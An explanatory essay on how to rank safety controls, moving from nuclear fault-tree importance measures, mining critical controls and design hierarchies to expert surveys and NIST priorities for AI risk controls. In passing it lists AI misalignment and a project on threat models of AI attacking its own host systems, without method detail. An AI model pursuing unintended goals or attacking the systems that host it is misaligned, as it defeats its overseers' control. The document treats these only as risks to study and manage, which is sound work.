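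A cut set is a combination of simple events that is enough to cause the accident. It is minimal if removing any one event would prevent the accident. Together, the minimal cut sets cover every way the analysts know the accident can happen. A reactor has so many that analysts drop the least likely. For a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the Nuclear Energy Institute recommends keeping, at a minimum, every cut set with a frequency of 1 in 10 billion a year or higher.

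Suppose a chemical works stores a toxic liquid in a tank. About once a century, a fault leaves the inflow running when the tank is full, so this initiating event has a frequency of 0.01 a year. Two barriers can prevent a spill. The first is an alarm with an operator who closes a valve by hand, which fails 1 time in 10, and the second is an automatic shut-off, which fails 1 time in 100. A spill requires the fault and both barrier failures, which together form the only minimal cut set, so the frequency of a spill is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Nobody could observe a rate that low at one site, but the staff can test the shut-off a few hundred times and count the failures.

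### Measures of importance

The next step is to work out how much each barrier matters. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defined two measures that the nuclear industry still uses.

A barrier's risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would increase if that barrier were certain to fail. If the operator never responded, spills would happen 10 times in 100,000 years instead of once, so the operator's risk achievement worth is 10. For the shut-off it is 100.

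Risk reduction worth is how many times smaller the risk would be if the barrier never failed. In this example it is infinite for both barriers, because a perfect operator or a perfect shut-off would make the spill impossible. The industry often uses a related measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, which is the share of total risk from cut sets containing the barrier's failure. Here it is 100% for both barriers.

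Risk achievement worth rates the shut-off as ten times as important as the operator, while the other two measures rate them equally. The shut-off scores so high because it is already reliable, so losing it would raise the plant's risk more. Vesely and colleagues recommended using risk reduction worth to decide what to improve, and risk achievement worth to decide what to maintain most carefully. A manager who used risk achievement worth to decide what to improve would spend money on perfecting the shut-off, even though a tenfold improvement in either barrier would cut the risk equally and an operator who misses 1 alarm in 10 is probably cheaper to improve.

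These measures are useful because they take account of the other controls. On its own, the operator would cut spills from 1,000 to 100 per 100,000 years, a standalone effect of 900. With the shut-off in place, the operator cuts them only from 10 to 1, a marginal risk reduction of 9. Risk achievement worth expresses this marginal effect as a ratio, which is what someone needs when deciding whether a control can be removed. It can't rank controls that the plant doesn't have yet, so analysts have to add each of those to the tree and recalculate.

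### One sensor for two barriers

Now suppose that the alarm and the shut-off both rely on the same level sensor. If the sensor sticks, the operator hears no alarm and the shut-off doesn't close. Let the probability of this be 0.001. The tree now has a second minimal cut set, the inflow fault and the stuck sensor, which adds 0.01 × 0.001, or another 1 in 100,000 a year. This doubles the risk, even though the sensor fails only a tenth as often as the shut-off and a hundredth as often as the operator.

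| Failure | Probability | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator doesn't respond | 0.1 | 50% | 2 | 5.5 |
| Shut-off breaks | 0.01 | 50% | 2 | about 50 |
| Shared sensor sticks | 0.001 | 50% | 2 | 500 |

The Fussell-Vesely shares add up to more than 100% because the operator and the shut-off belong to the same cut set.

Improving the operator's response tenfold now reduces the risk only from 2.0 to 1.1 in 100,000, and even a perfect operator would leave a risk of 1.0. Without the shared sensor, the same improvement would have reduced the risk from 1.0 to 0.1. A manager who didn't know about the shared sensor would believe the remaining risk was 0.1 when it was 1.1. Making the sensor ten times more reliable, for instance by adding another of a different type, also reduces the risk to 1.1. Making both improvements reduces it to 0.2.

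Testing can easily miss a shared failure like this. If the barriers failed independently, the shut-off would fail in 1 of every 100 cases in which the operator's barrier failed. With the shared sensor, it fails in about 2. The staff would need roughly 1,000 tests to see 100 failures of the operator's barrier, and even then the difference between 1 and 2 could be chance. People usually find shared failures by looking for things that barriers have in common, such as a sensor, a power supply, a maintenance crew or a room that could flood.

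### How American reactors use the ranking

Nuclear regulators originally decided which equipment mattered without calculating probabilities. They chose a set of accidents that a plant must withstand, and classified any equipment needed to withstand them as "safety-related". Such equipment gets testing, documentation and quality checks beyond normal industrial practice. The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that when plants later built risk models, they found that some safety-related equipment mattered little and some equipment outside the category mattered a lot.

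In November 2004 the NRC adopted a voluntary rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that lets plants redistribute this effort. The current text, in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, defines four classes.

| | Significant for safety | Low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Class 1: special treatment stays | Class 3: lighter requirements |
| Not safety-related | Class 2: the plant checks that its treatment is good enough | Class 4: lighter requirements |

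Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's method, one acceptable way to apply the rule, a component is a candidate for high significance if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005, its own risk achievement worth is above 2, or the risk achievement worth of a shared failure involving it is above 20. The last threshold is higher because a shared failure disables several components at once.

The Institute gives the example of a valve that is one of three similar ones. Its individual risk achievement worth is 1.7, which is under the threshold, so someone who judged the valves one at a time by this measure could call each of them dispensable. But a shared failure that stops all three valves from opening has a risk achievement worth of 54, which makes all three candidates for high significance. Shared failures also account for about half of the valve's Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.011.

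If a component falls below all three thresholds, analysts test how far the result depends on their assumptions. They set the probabilities of human error to the top of their plausible range and then to the bottom, and do the same for shared failures. They test low values because Fussell-Vesely importance is a share of total risk, so exaggerating the risk in one part of the model makes everything else look less important. For the same reason, they assess fires, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown separately, and if an overestimated flood risk dominates the results, they recalculate without it.

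A panel of people who know the plant then reviews the results. It can raise a component's rating, but can't lower one that comes from the main risk model or from a check on defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. Components with low ratings stay in use. Class 3 equipment still needs periodic inspection and testing, and if it starts to fail more often than the risk model predicted, the plant must adjust the equipment's treatment or rating. The plant uses the ranking to decide how much attention each control gets, which is much safer than using uncertain numbers to decide which controls to remove.

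In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the NRC, before it adopted the rule, about relying on these measures. The committee preferred to calculate how each decision would change the frequency of accidents, but accepted importance measures as a substitute where that calculation isn't possible. Special treatment is such a case, because nobody had quantified how much the extra paperwork and testing reduce accidents. The industry's detailed models can estimate the safety benefit of a working valve, but not of the quality programme around it.

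The committee also objected that the thresholds were arbitrary, since different applications used different ones and nobody knew how they related to the frequency of accidents. The measures also depend on the risk model, and a model that leaves out fires or human error distorts them all. A group of components can matter even if no single member does. Suppose 100 valves each have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.004, just under the threshold, and no two are in the same cut set. Together they account for 40% of the risk. If lighter maintenance doubled the failure rate of one valve, the risk would rise by 0.4%, but doubling the rate for all 100 would raise it by 40%.

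The rule deals with part of this. Plants must categorise whole systems and show that any increase in risk from lighter treatment is small, taking shared causes of failure into account, but the thresholds are still conventions. In July 2026 the NRC proposed giving risk models more weight elsewhere in its rules. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that plants could use numerical results to show that a change to the facility adds no more than a minimal risk. If the NRC adopts the proposal, errors in the models will matter more.

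### Critical controls in mining

Mining companies use a simpler method that needs no fault tree. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body, described it in its *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2015). According to Mining Technology's account of the guide, companies often understood the risks before an accident, but their controls "were not always effectively implemented". The insurance data suggest a similar problem in cybersecurity.

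The process has nine steps. A company plans the work, identifies the events it most needs to prevent, lists the controls against each one and selects the few that are critical. It then defines how each critical control must perform and makes someone accountable for it. The last three steps are to adapt the plan to each site, verify the controls and respond when one falls short.

A control usually counts as critical if losing it would raise the risk substantially even with all the other controls in place. This test applies the idea of risk achievement worth, using judgement instead of a calculation. Controls that protect against several different disasters also tend to qualify. Wolters Kluwer (2022) adds that critical controls should be measurable, because a company can't verify a control it can't measure.

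For a methane explosion in a coal mine, the full list of controls might include ventilation, gas monitors that cut the electricity, a ban on lighters, training, warning signs and safety talks before each shift. The company might decide that only ventilation and the automatic power cut are critical. The performance standard for the power cut might require it to act within a set number of seconds when methane passes a set level. Its owner might be the mine's electrical engineer, and its verification might be a weekly test with a sample of gas. If the test fails, work in that area stops until somebody fixes the fault. The safety talks continue, but senior staff don't spend time auditing them.

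The method puts scarce attention where it probably matters most, and it produces evidence without an accident. Wilkinson's *Preventing unwanted events critical controls* states as its basic assumption that companies do better to find weak controls before an accident than through an investigation afterwards. The operators of a mine that has never had an explosion can still learn that its power cutoff failed 3 of the last 50 tests.

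The selection step is weaker because it depends on participants' judgement and tests one control at a time. Three gas monitors that back each other up might each seem dispensable, like the three valves, and the company could then overlook a shared fault that disables them all. The method's long use is also not strong evidence that it prevents deaths, since companies that adopt it may be improving in other ways. ICMM published a new edition of its guide in April 2026 with stronger criteria for choosing and verifying critical controls. Nkomfe (2026), in *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety*, reports that the new edition draws on a decade of members' experience and adds readiness checks and assessments of how mature a company's process is.

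### Design it out, then guard, then warn

Product designers often rank controls by type. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide for writers of international standards, sets a fixed order of preference. Designers should first remove the hazard through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. For a lawnmower, that could mean choosing a blade that can't throw stones, then fitting a cover, then adding a warning label.

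The tank shows why this order often works. If each delivery lorry carries less liquid than the tank has room for, a single delivery can't overfill it, so the operator, shut-off and sensor matter little. Design changes like this make the initiating event less likely, and that event is in every cut set. Making the inflow fault ten times rarer cuts the risk from 2.0 to 0.2 in 100,000, while making operator failure ten times rarer cuts it only to 1.1 in 100,000. A warning has a high probability of failure because it depends on somebody reading and obeying it.

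The order needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive for accidents that have never happened. But it assumes that designers can separate the hazard from the benefit. A saw has to be able to cut, so its designer can only guard the blade. It also assumes that the new design brings no comparable danger. Smaller deliveries to the tank mean more lorries on the road and more hose connections that could leak. And it ranks types of control rather than specific controls, so it can mislead when the design change is partial and the guard is very good. Halving the frequency of the inflow fault would leave a risk of 1.0, while adding a third barrier, with its own sensor, that fails 1 time in 100 would leave 0.02.

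Designers also need to know how people will use the product. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, favour Guide 51 over more general standards for advanced AI because it focuses on harm to people. They also point out that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on users' prompts and the tools users connect.

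In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the related complaint that the safety arguments AI developers and researchers have produced so far mostly concern tests on a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash during testing. Their example of an earlier measure is changing how a model is trained so that it is less able to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is the AI equivalent of designing the hazard out. As with the saw, it can also remove something useful, since some of the same knowledge is used in medicine.

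### How the size of the loss changes the order

The controls discussed so far all act on the same accident. Most organisations also have to choose between preventing frequent small losses and preventing a rare disaster, and that choice depends heavily on how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose a company can afford only one of two controls that cost the same. Control A prevents £100,000 of small losses every year. Control B halves the probability of a catastrophe, currently 1 in 1,000 a year, so it reduces the expected annual loss by 0.0005 times the cost of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost £100 million, B is worth £50,000 a year and A is better. If it would cost £1 billion, B is worth £500,000 a year, five times as much as A. The two controls are worth the same if it would cost £200 million. Few people could say with confidence whether a disaster that has never happened would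 cost £100 million or £1 billion, and its probability may be just as uncertain.

The company is also unlikely to discover a mistake through experience, because even without B it has a 99% chance of avoiding the catastrophe over the next ten years. A manager who chose A can then point to ten years of savings, even if B was the better choice.

The simplest approach is to choose the control that removes the most expected loss, as in the calculations for ordinary attacks. This puts every harm on one scale and forces people to state their estimates. One objection is that an average is a poor guide for a company that a single loss would bankrupt, or for a society facing harm it can't reverse, because neither would have enough years afterward for its losses to average out. Another is that very large stakes can outweigh every other consideration. If somebody claims that the catastrophe would cause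 a billion units of loss, B removes an expected 500,000 units a year, and would still beat A by a factor of five if the probability were 10,000 times lower. The budget then goes to whoever describes the worst disaster, even though nobody can check the probability used to justify it.

### Limits on tail risk

Tail risk is the risk of rare, extreme outcomes. An organisation can cap it directly, for instance by requiring that the chance of the catastrophe stay below 1 in 1,500 a year. The company would then have to buy B, whatever A saves. It could also measure the average loss in the worst 1% of years. A tenth of those years contain the catastrophe, so a loss of 100,000 units adds 10,000 to that average, and B halves this contribution. Even with the lower loss of 10,000 units, B reduces the average by 500, far more than A is likely to.

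The ranking depends on the measure of loss. Some organisations instead use the loss that they exceed in only 1 year in 100. The catastrophe happens in only 1 year in 1,000, so it doesn't affect that figure, and B would seem worthless.

Another weakness of limits is that nobody can tell from experience whether a plant meets them, so an analyst under pressure can adjust a few assumptions until the estimated risk falls just below the line. Once a plant meets the limit, the limit gives no reason to make further improvements, even nearly free ones. Limits set for each site can also allow a large total risk. If 400 sites each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4% a year.

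### A reserved budget

Another option is to set aside part of the budget, say a fifth, for controls against catastrophes, and to rank those controls only against each other. This avoids comparing a few stolen laptops with an explosion, and it stops frequent incidents from taking all the money because they are in the news every month. However, the fraction is arbitrary, and managers will learn to describe their favourite projects as protection against catastrophe. The reserve can also reduce average savings. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, the reserve buys B, which saves 5 units a year on average, instead of A, which saves 10. The difference is in effect an insurance premium, and the company should decide whether it is willing to pay it. Even so, a reserve is probably the easiest safeguard for an organisation whose estimates are too poor to support anything more precise.

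### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires companies to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly, a company must keep adding controls until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If B is worth 5 units a year and costs 8, a company comparing expected losses would reject it, but the British test would probably require it. The test leaves a margin for underestimated risks and sets no fixed limit at which a company can stop. Its weakness is that people disagree about what is reasonable and how large a disproportion counts as gross.

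The United States is debating a similar rule for radiation. For about 50 years, nuclear plants and hospitals have had to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop the second requirement and keep the limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that facilities would instead have to take set precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, objects that the present duty is open-ended. He says in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) that designers of new reactors can't tell how much shielding would count as reasonable.

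The dispute depends partly on whether small doses do harm. The NRC's limits rest on a model in which any extra dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. If that is right, a dose just under the limit is nearly as harmful as one just over it, so there is good reason to keep reducing doses. If there is a safe threshold, reducing doses further below it is wasted effort. The proposal keeps limits based on the model but drops a duty that follows naturally from it. That is hard to justify on scientific grounds alone, though a clearer rule may still be easier to enforce.

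This dispute is about everyday exposure, where people can measure doses. The NRC concluded that the principle can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit", but that reasoning would be much riskier applied to catastrophes. Almost no control against a 1-in-1,000-year disaster could show a measurable benefit, so a regulator who demanded one would remove good controls along with useless ones.

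An organisation can also combine these rules by setting a limit that excludes the worst options, then requiring any further reductions in risk that are reasonably practicable, much as dose limits and the older principle have worked together. Expected loss is then most useful for choosing among controls against losses that the organisation can survive.

### When somebody wants the accident

All of these calculations use probabilities of failure, which can be badly misleading when the danger comes from an intelligent adversary. Unlike a mechanical fault in a pump, a saboteur would wait to strike until the backup is out of service.

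In the tank example, the automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are random and an attacker can try 300 times without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. If the attacker finds out what makes the shut-off fail, every later attempt will succeed. The attacker will also look for the shared sensor, because disabling it defeats both barriers. The 0.001 probability that the sensor sticks covers only accidents and does not include tampering.

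With attackers, the frequency of the initiating event also depends on the barriers. Accidental inflow faults happen about once a century however good the barriers are, but attackers try more often when they expect to succeed. A stronger barrier may deter them, making it more valuable than the tree implies. It may also send them to a weaker site, in which case it is worth less to society than to the owner. If a plant relaxes its checks on equipment with low importance scores, that equipment may even become a better target.

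Software can cause similar trouble without an attacker, as the two email filters that shared an engine did. AI safeguards built on similar models may also cause it.

Even if the probabilities aren't useful, the cut sets still show which combinations of failures, whether accidental or deliberate, would be enough to cause the catastrophe. Defenders can look for the smallest combinations and estimate how much skill, time and access an attacker would need for each. Ziosi and colleagues mention a safety goal of this type, that no single failure should cause loss of life. If that goal is applied to what follows the inflow fault, it rules out the shared sensor, however rarely the sensor sticks.

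## How experts and standards bodies have ranked AI controls

Attempts to rank AI controls have relied mainly on expert opinion, because most AI safeguards have no test record comparable to the decades of plant data on how often pumps and valves fail. Researchers have surveyed specialists about which measures they expect to work, and standards bodies have tried to set priorities through workshops and public comments.

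### Twenty-seven measures against systemic risks

The European Union's AI Act singles out the largest general-purpose models because they could pose "systemic" risks, meaning harms that spread widely through society. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on what would reduce four of these risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The researchers collected measures from published proposals, tested a list of 37 on 15 people at an AI safety conference, and settled on 27. Of the 303 experts they approached, 76 completed the survey in summer 2024.

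The experts rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk. They were told to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Eight measures did well on both questions.

| Measure | Lowest agreement for any of the four risks | Highest agreement |
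|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of safety incidents and security threats | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% | 86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests for dangerous abilities | 63% | 83% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59% | 79% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51% | 78% |
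| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

More than 40% of the experts put each of these in their top ten, and almost two-thirds included third-party audits.

Agreement on filters varied by 33 percentage points depending on the risk, while agreement on whistleblower protections varied by only 9. A likely reason is that a filter can look for malware or the genome of a virus but may miss bias spread thinly over thousands of ordinary answers, whereas an employee can report almost any kind of problem. In written comments, experts similarly expected emergency drills to help in sudden crises but less against bias or slow damage to democracy. A developer worried mainly about one risk should therefore look at the ratings for that risk.

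The percentages show how many experts expect a measure to help, not how much they expect it to help. If 90% of experts think a measure would cut a risk by 2%, and 60% think another would cut it by half, the first measure gets the higher score. Broad approval was also likely from the start, because one criterion for including a measure was that experts had already recommended it for similar risks.

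The survey's instruction to assume good execution matters even more, because much of the difference between firms in the insurance data came from how well they implemented their controls. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may have made the measures look more effective than they would be in practice. They also say that respondents who agreed a measure would work did not necessarily support adopting it, since the survey left out costs.

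Five of the eight leading measures (incident reports, risk assessments, whistleblower protections, audits and outside assessment of testing) mainly produce information. They reduce risk only if somebody then delays a release, fixes the model or restricts access. Red lines are one way to make that happen, but they scored lower. Audits and red lines are probably each worth little without the other, which a survey that rates them separately can't show.

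The question about the ten best measures comes closer to asking about a whole set. Banning high-stakes uses ranked higher on this question than when experts rated each measure separately, while giving vetted outside researchers access to models ranked lower. The experts may have considered overlap, since auditors also examine models from outside. But the researchers warn that such shifts could reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey. They also published only how often each measure appeared in a top ten. There are more than 8 million ways to choose ten measures from 27, and the ten most popular may form a set that no expert chose.

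At least 91% of the experts treated each measure as feasible, but that figure appears to include everyone who did not mark the measure "not feasible". Experts could choose that option if the science or technology was too immature for robust use, so the figure is little evidence of whether a company could afford the measure or find the staff. The 24 experts who commented on feasibility were more doubtful. Several questioned whether anyone can assess a model's risks before training it, because its abilities are hard to forecast.

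Identity checks on customers received the most "not feasible" answers, at 9%, followed by unlearning at 8%. Unlearning removes specific harmful abilities from a trained model, so it is close to designing the hazard out, which ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks first. But the experts rated it fairly low, partly because a user might be able to recover the removed abilities. Guide 51's preference for design changes is little help when a particular change doesn't work reliably yet. The experts' rating may be out of date, since the survey covered models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

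Industry was also poorly represented. People from companies made up 17% of those approached but only 8% of those who finished (about six people). Academics and non-profit staff made up 80%, so the people who run these controls every day had little influence on the results.

### Two rankings of AI security projects

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026) tried to include cost. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, did most of the work. They ranked projects for governments, companies and researchers, so many entries are ways to develop better controls rather than controls a company could install immediately.

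More than 20 experts took part. Five early interviews helped produce a list of 60 projects, which grew to 68 after a workshop. The 14 workshop participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5, and seven other experts rated the effort it would take. Two researchers then searched public sources for existing efforts that were large enough to make substantial progress. The cost-effectiveness score is

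average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

For example, a project with an importance of 40, an effort of 5 and three existing efforts would score 40/(5 × 4), or 2. With no existing efforts, it would score 8. The formula assumes that every effort on a project, including the new one, contributes an equal share of the project's value.

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted the scale from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that the raters had seen. A rating of 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4. These are the top ten projects by each score:

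| Rank | By importance | By cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI (46.89) | Hub for AI security resources (2.29) |
| 2 | Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI labs (46.75) | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems (1.74) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.00) | Specifications for top-tier red teaming (1.27) |
| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects data and models while in use (42.73) | Incident response playbooks (1.00) |
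| 5 | AI that writes more secure code (41.00) | Risk management framework for AI agents (0.84) |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships for large security investments (38.50) | Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems (0.65) |
| 7 | Better channels for sharing information across industry and government (37.89) | Protocols for reporting incidents (0.59) |
| 8 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems (36.83) | Technical security standards (0.54) |
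| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights (35.54) | Analysis of which AI abilities lead to which harms (0.53) |
| 10 | Formal verification of security properties (35.20) | Standard terminology (0.51) |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system can't do certain things.

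Only audit protocols appear in both columns. The paper's published list of cost-effective priorities omits them because they are already in its list of important ones, so someone who read only the cost-effective list would miss the project with the strongest case for being both important and cost-effective. The list also adds government background checks for staff, which ranked eleventh, and merges three projects on sharing information.

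The lists differ mainly because the projects' difficulty varies far more than their importance. Among the 20 projects with published scores, the highest importance is about five times the lowest. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness score gives the part of the formula that covers effort and existing work, which is about 4 for the resource hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. The second list is therefore largely a ranking by ease, and the resource hub comes first although it has the lowest importance of the 20.

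This may suit a small funder looking for a quick, useful project. It is a poor basis for a defence, because written guidance and standard terminology won't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights from insecure hardware.

The order of the top ten projects on the importance list also means little, though they may still be a reasonable group of important projects. The deterrence strategy's average of 46.89 is possible on this scale only if nine people rated it and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, its score would have fallen by 10 points, moving it from first place to seventh. The same arithmetic shows that sharing threat intelligence had a higher average on the original scale, about 4.3 against 4.0 for the deterrence strategy, so the deterrence strategy came first only because of the conversion.

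Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular sells services matching audit protocols and red-teaming specifications, which ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's staff also helped design the method. RAND had independent reviewers who knew of the disclosure check for bias, and the scores came from the panels, so there is no particular reason to think anyone steered the results. Still, many people who understand AI security well enough to rate it also earn a living from it. Groš made a similar complaint about the CIS Controls.

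### What experts expect mitigation to achieve

A much larger panel has judged risks instead of controls. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. Saeri also led the team that compiled the 831 measures. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

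For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments continued as they were, and once assuming that those bodies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

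Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, with a median of 0.44. The effect on the estimated chance of catastrophe was more striking:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
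| Competitive dynamics, or "racing" | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment, or systems pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigation, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The experts thus expected ordinary, affordable controls to prevent a large share of catastrophes but leave a risk that few other industries would accept.

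The severity scale makes the benefit look smaller than these estimates imply. Dangerous capabilities had an average severity of 3.49 under business as usual, so a fall of half a point would be about 14%. But the chance of catastrophe fell by 44%, and catastrophes account for most of the expected loss when one can kill more people than thousands of lesser accidents. A cost-benefit analysis based on severity points would therefore probably undervalue mitigation.

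The estimates are uncertain. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Their description of pragmatic mitigations was also short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a licensing system. The improvements ranged only from 0.36 to 0.53 points for risks as different as fraud and bioweapons, which suggests that many experts applied a general discount for "some effort" instead of considering particular controls.

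The study did not examine which mitigations work or how easily each risk can be reduced, so its ranking can't be converted into a ranking of controls. A severe risk with no good control may deserve less of a company's budget than a milder one that a cheap control would nearly eliminate. The results are more useful for deciding where to look for controls and for showing that several severe risks may need more than cost-effective improvements to current practice.

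The wording of a question can also change the ranking. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when all the experts named the three that concerned them most, but twentieth by average severity. This is partly because experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the full list.

### Where the panels agree, and what separate ratings miss

Outside audits and sharing information about incidents did well with both panels that rated measures. Information sharing had the highest agreement in the 2024 survey, and two of the ten security projects that the other panel rated most important concern it. These results are some evidence for both measures, although both teams recruited partly through professional networks and the participants probably shared many of the same ideas.

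The panels diverged on protecting model weights. Experts in the 2024 survey gave mixed ratings to "advanced information security", described as protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. In the security ranking, confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware for weights were both in the top ten out of 68 for importance. The panels were answering different questions, since stolen weights matter a great deal to AI security and much less to biased hiring. A ranking should therefore always specify the harm it is meant to reduce, and averaging the two lists will produce an order that suits neither purpose.

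None of these studies measured whether a control reduced harm. The cybersecurity professionals who judged 19 of the 20 CIS Controls "effective" had seen many of them fail, whereas experts on AI controls have far fewer failures to learn from. Expert ratings may be the best evidence available for a new control, but even when a hundred experts agree, their ratings are much weaker evidence than a good record of outcomes with and without the control.

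Even with better data on each control, rating controls separately can't show how much further risk each would remove once others are in place. Suppose a developer follows the 2024 survey and adopts risk assessments before release, third-party audits, and outside assessment of its tests. All three scored well, and all three look for dangerous abilities in a model before its public release. If the tests in the first assessment miss an ability, the auditors may well use similar tests and miss it too. A lower-rated measure, such as releasing the model in stages, might then reduce risk more, because it can reveal problems that no test covered.

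The security formula accounts for existing work only when it is on the same project. It scores confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware separately, even though both protect model weights and success with one could reduce the value of the other. The formula also divides a project's value equally among existing efforts, which is a crude way to estimate what a new one would add. Once one group has written a guide, nine more groups writing overlapping guides may add little, but ten groups that share incident reports may be worth more than ten times as much as one.

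With little extra effort, researchers could describe one scenario, such as a small group using a chatbot to develop a pathogen, list the controls the chatbot's developer already has, and ask how much each additional control would reduce the group's chance of success. The answers would still be opinions, but they would estimate the added benefit of each control, which is what matters for setting priorities. Some participants in the 2024 survey asked for specific scenarios of this kind.

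### NIST's argument for dropping priorities

Standards bodies have to decide whether to publish a ranking at all when the evidence is this weak. NIST first proposed one in December 2025, in the preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile*. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes, such as managing the identities and credentials of users, services and hardware, rather than controls.

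The draft gave each outcome a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational") in each of three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides for a public discussion, gives the example of managing identities and credentials, which has priority 1 for securing AI, 2 for defence and 1 for thwarting attackers.

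More than 1,400 comments followed, and many of them found the levels unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) set out four options for a meeting on April 28:

- keep the three levels and define them better
- add a fourth level for prerequisites, which organisations should deal with first
- replace the priorities with a label for how much AI changes each outcome
- drop the priorities and keep only the explanations and references

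NIST preferred the last option, mainly because the right order depends on the organisation. A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently, follow different rules and have different levels of experience. Groš raises the same objection to universal lists, and it is a serious one. But the draft already allowed organisations to change the priorities, and a default order helps most where nobody has the expertise to set one. The British study of Cyber Essentials also suggested that very different firms can start with the same controls. NIST would need to show that AI security varies much more between organisations than ordinary security does before concluding that no common starting point exists.

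The agency also argued that priorities would soon be out of date because AI changes quickly. That is true, but the profile's advice on AI would also go out of date. NIST could put the priorities in a separate online table and revise it more often than the main text, much as it added entries to SP 800-53 within weeks in 2025. Frequent changes have a drawback, as Australian agencies found when tougher requirements lowered their scores, but this matters less for voluntary guidance with no maturity levels to report.

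A more practical objection is that some organisations use several profiles at once. If their industry's profile uses a different scale from the AI profile, they have to reconcile the two, and different organisations may do so differently. Removing priorities from the AI profile avoids that conflict, but the only official order left is one that doesn't take AI into account.

NIST had a stronger argument about misunderstandings. A manager might fail to get money for something vital because the profile put it in the lowest level. NIST had called that level "foundational" while insisting that this did not mean low priority, which was bound to confuse people. The NSA had used the same word for two of its top-ranked controls. Similar misreadings may be why NIST dropped its SP 800-53 priority codes. But a clearer name would fix part of the problem, and a manager with no priorities to cite may find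 it equally hard to get money for the most urgent work.

The comments don't provide much support for removing the priorities either. The main requests NIST lists were for different terms, an additional level, better definitions, an explanation of why the same outcome had different priorities in different areas, and more clarity about how NIST had chosen the priorities. Removing them would end the confusion but wouldn't explain how NIST chose them. NIST should publish its method if it has one it can defend. Otherwise, leaving the priorities out is better than publishing numbers that look more authoritative than they are.

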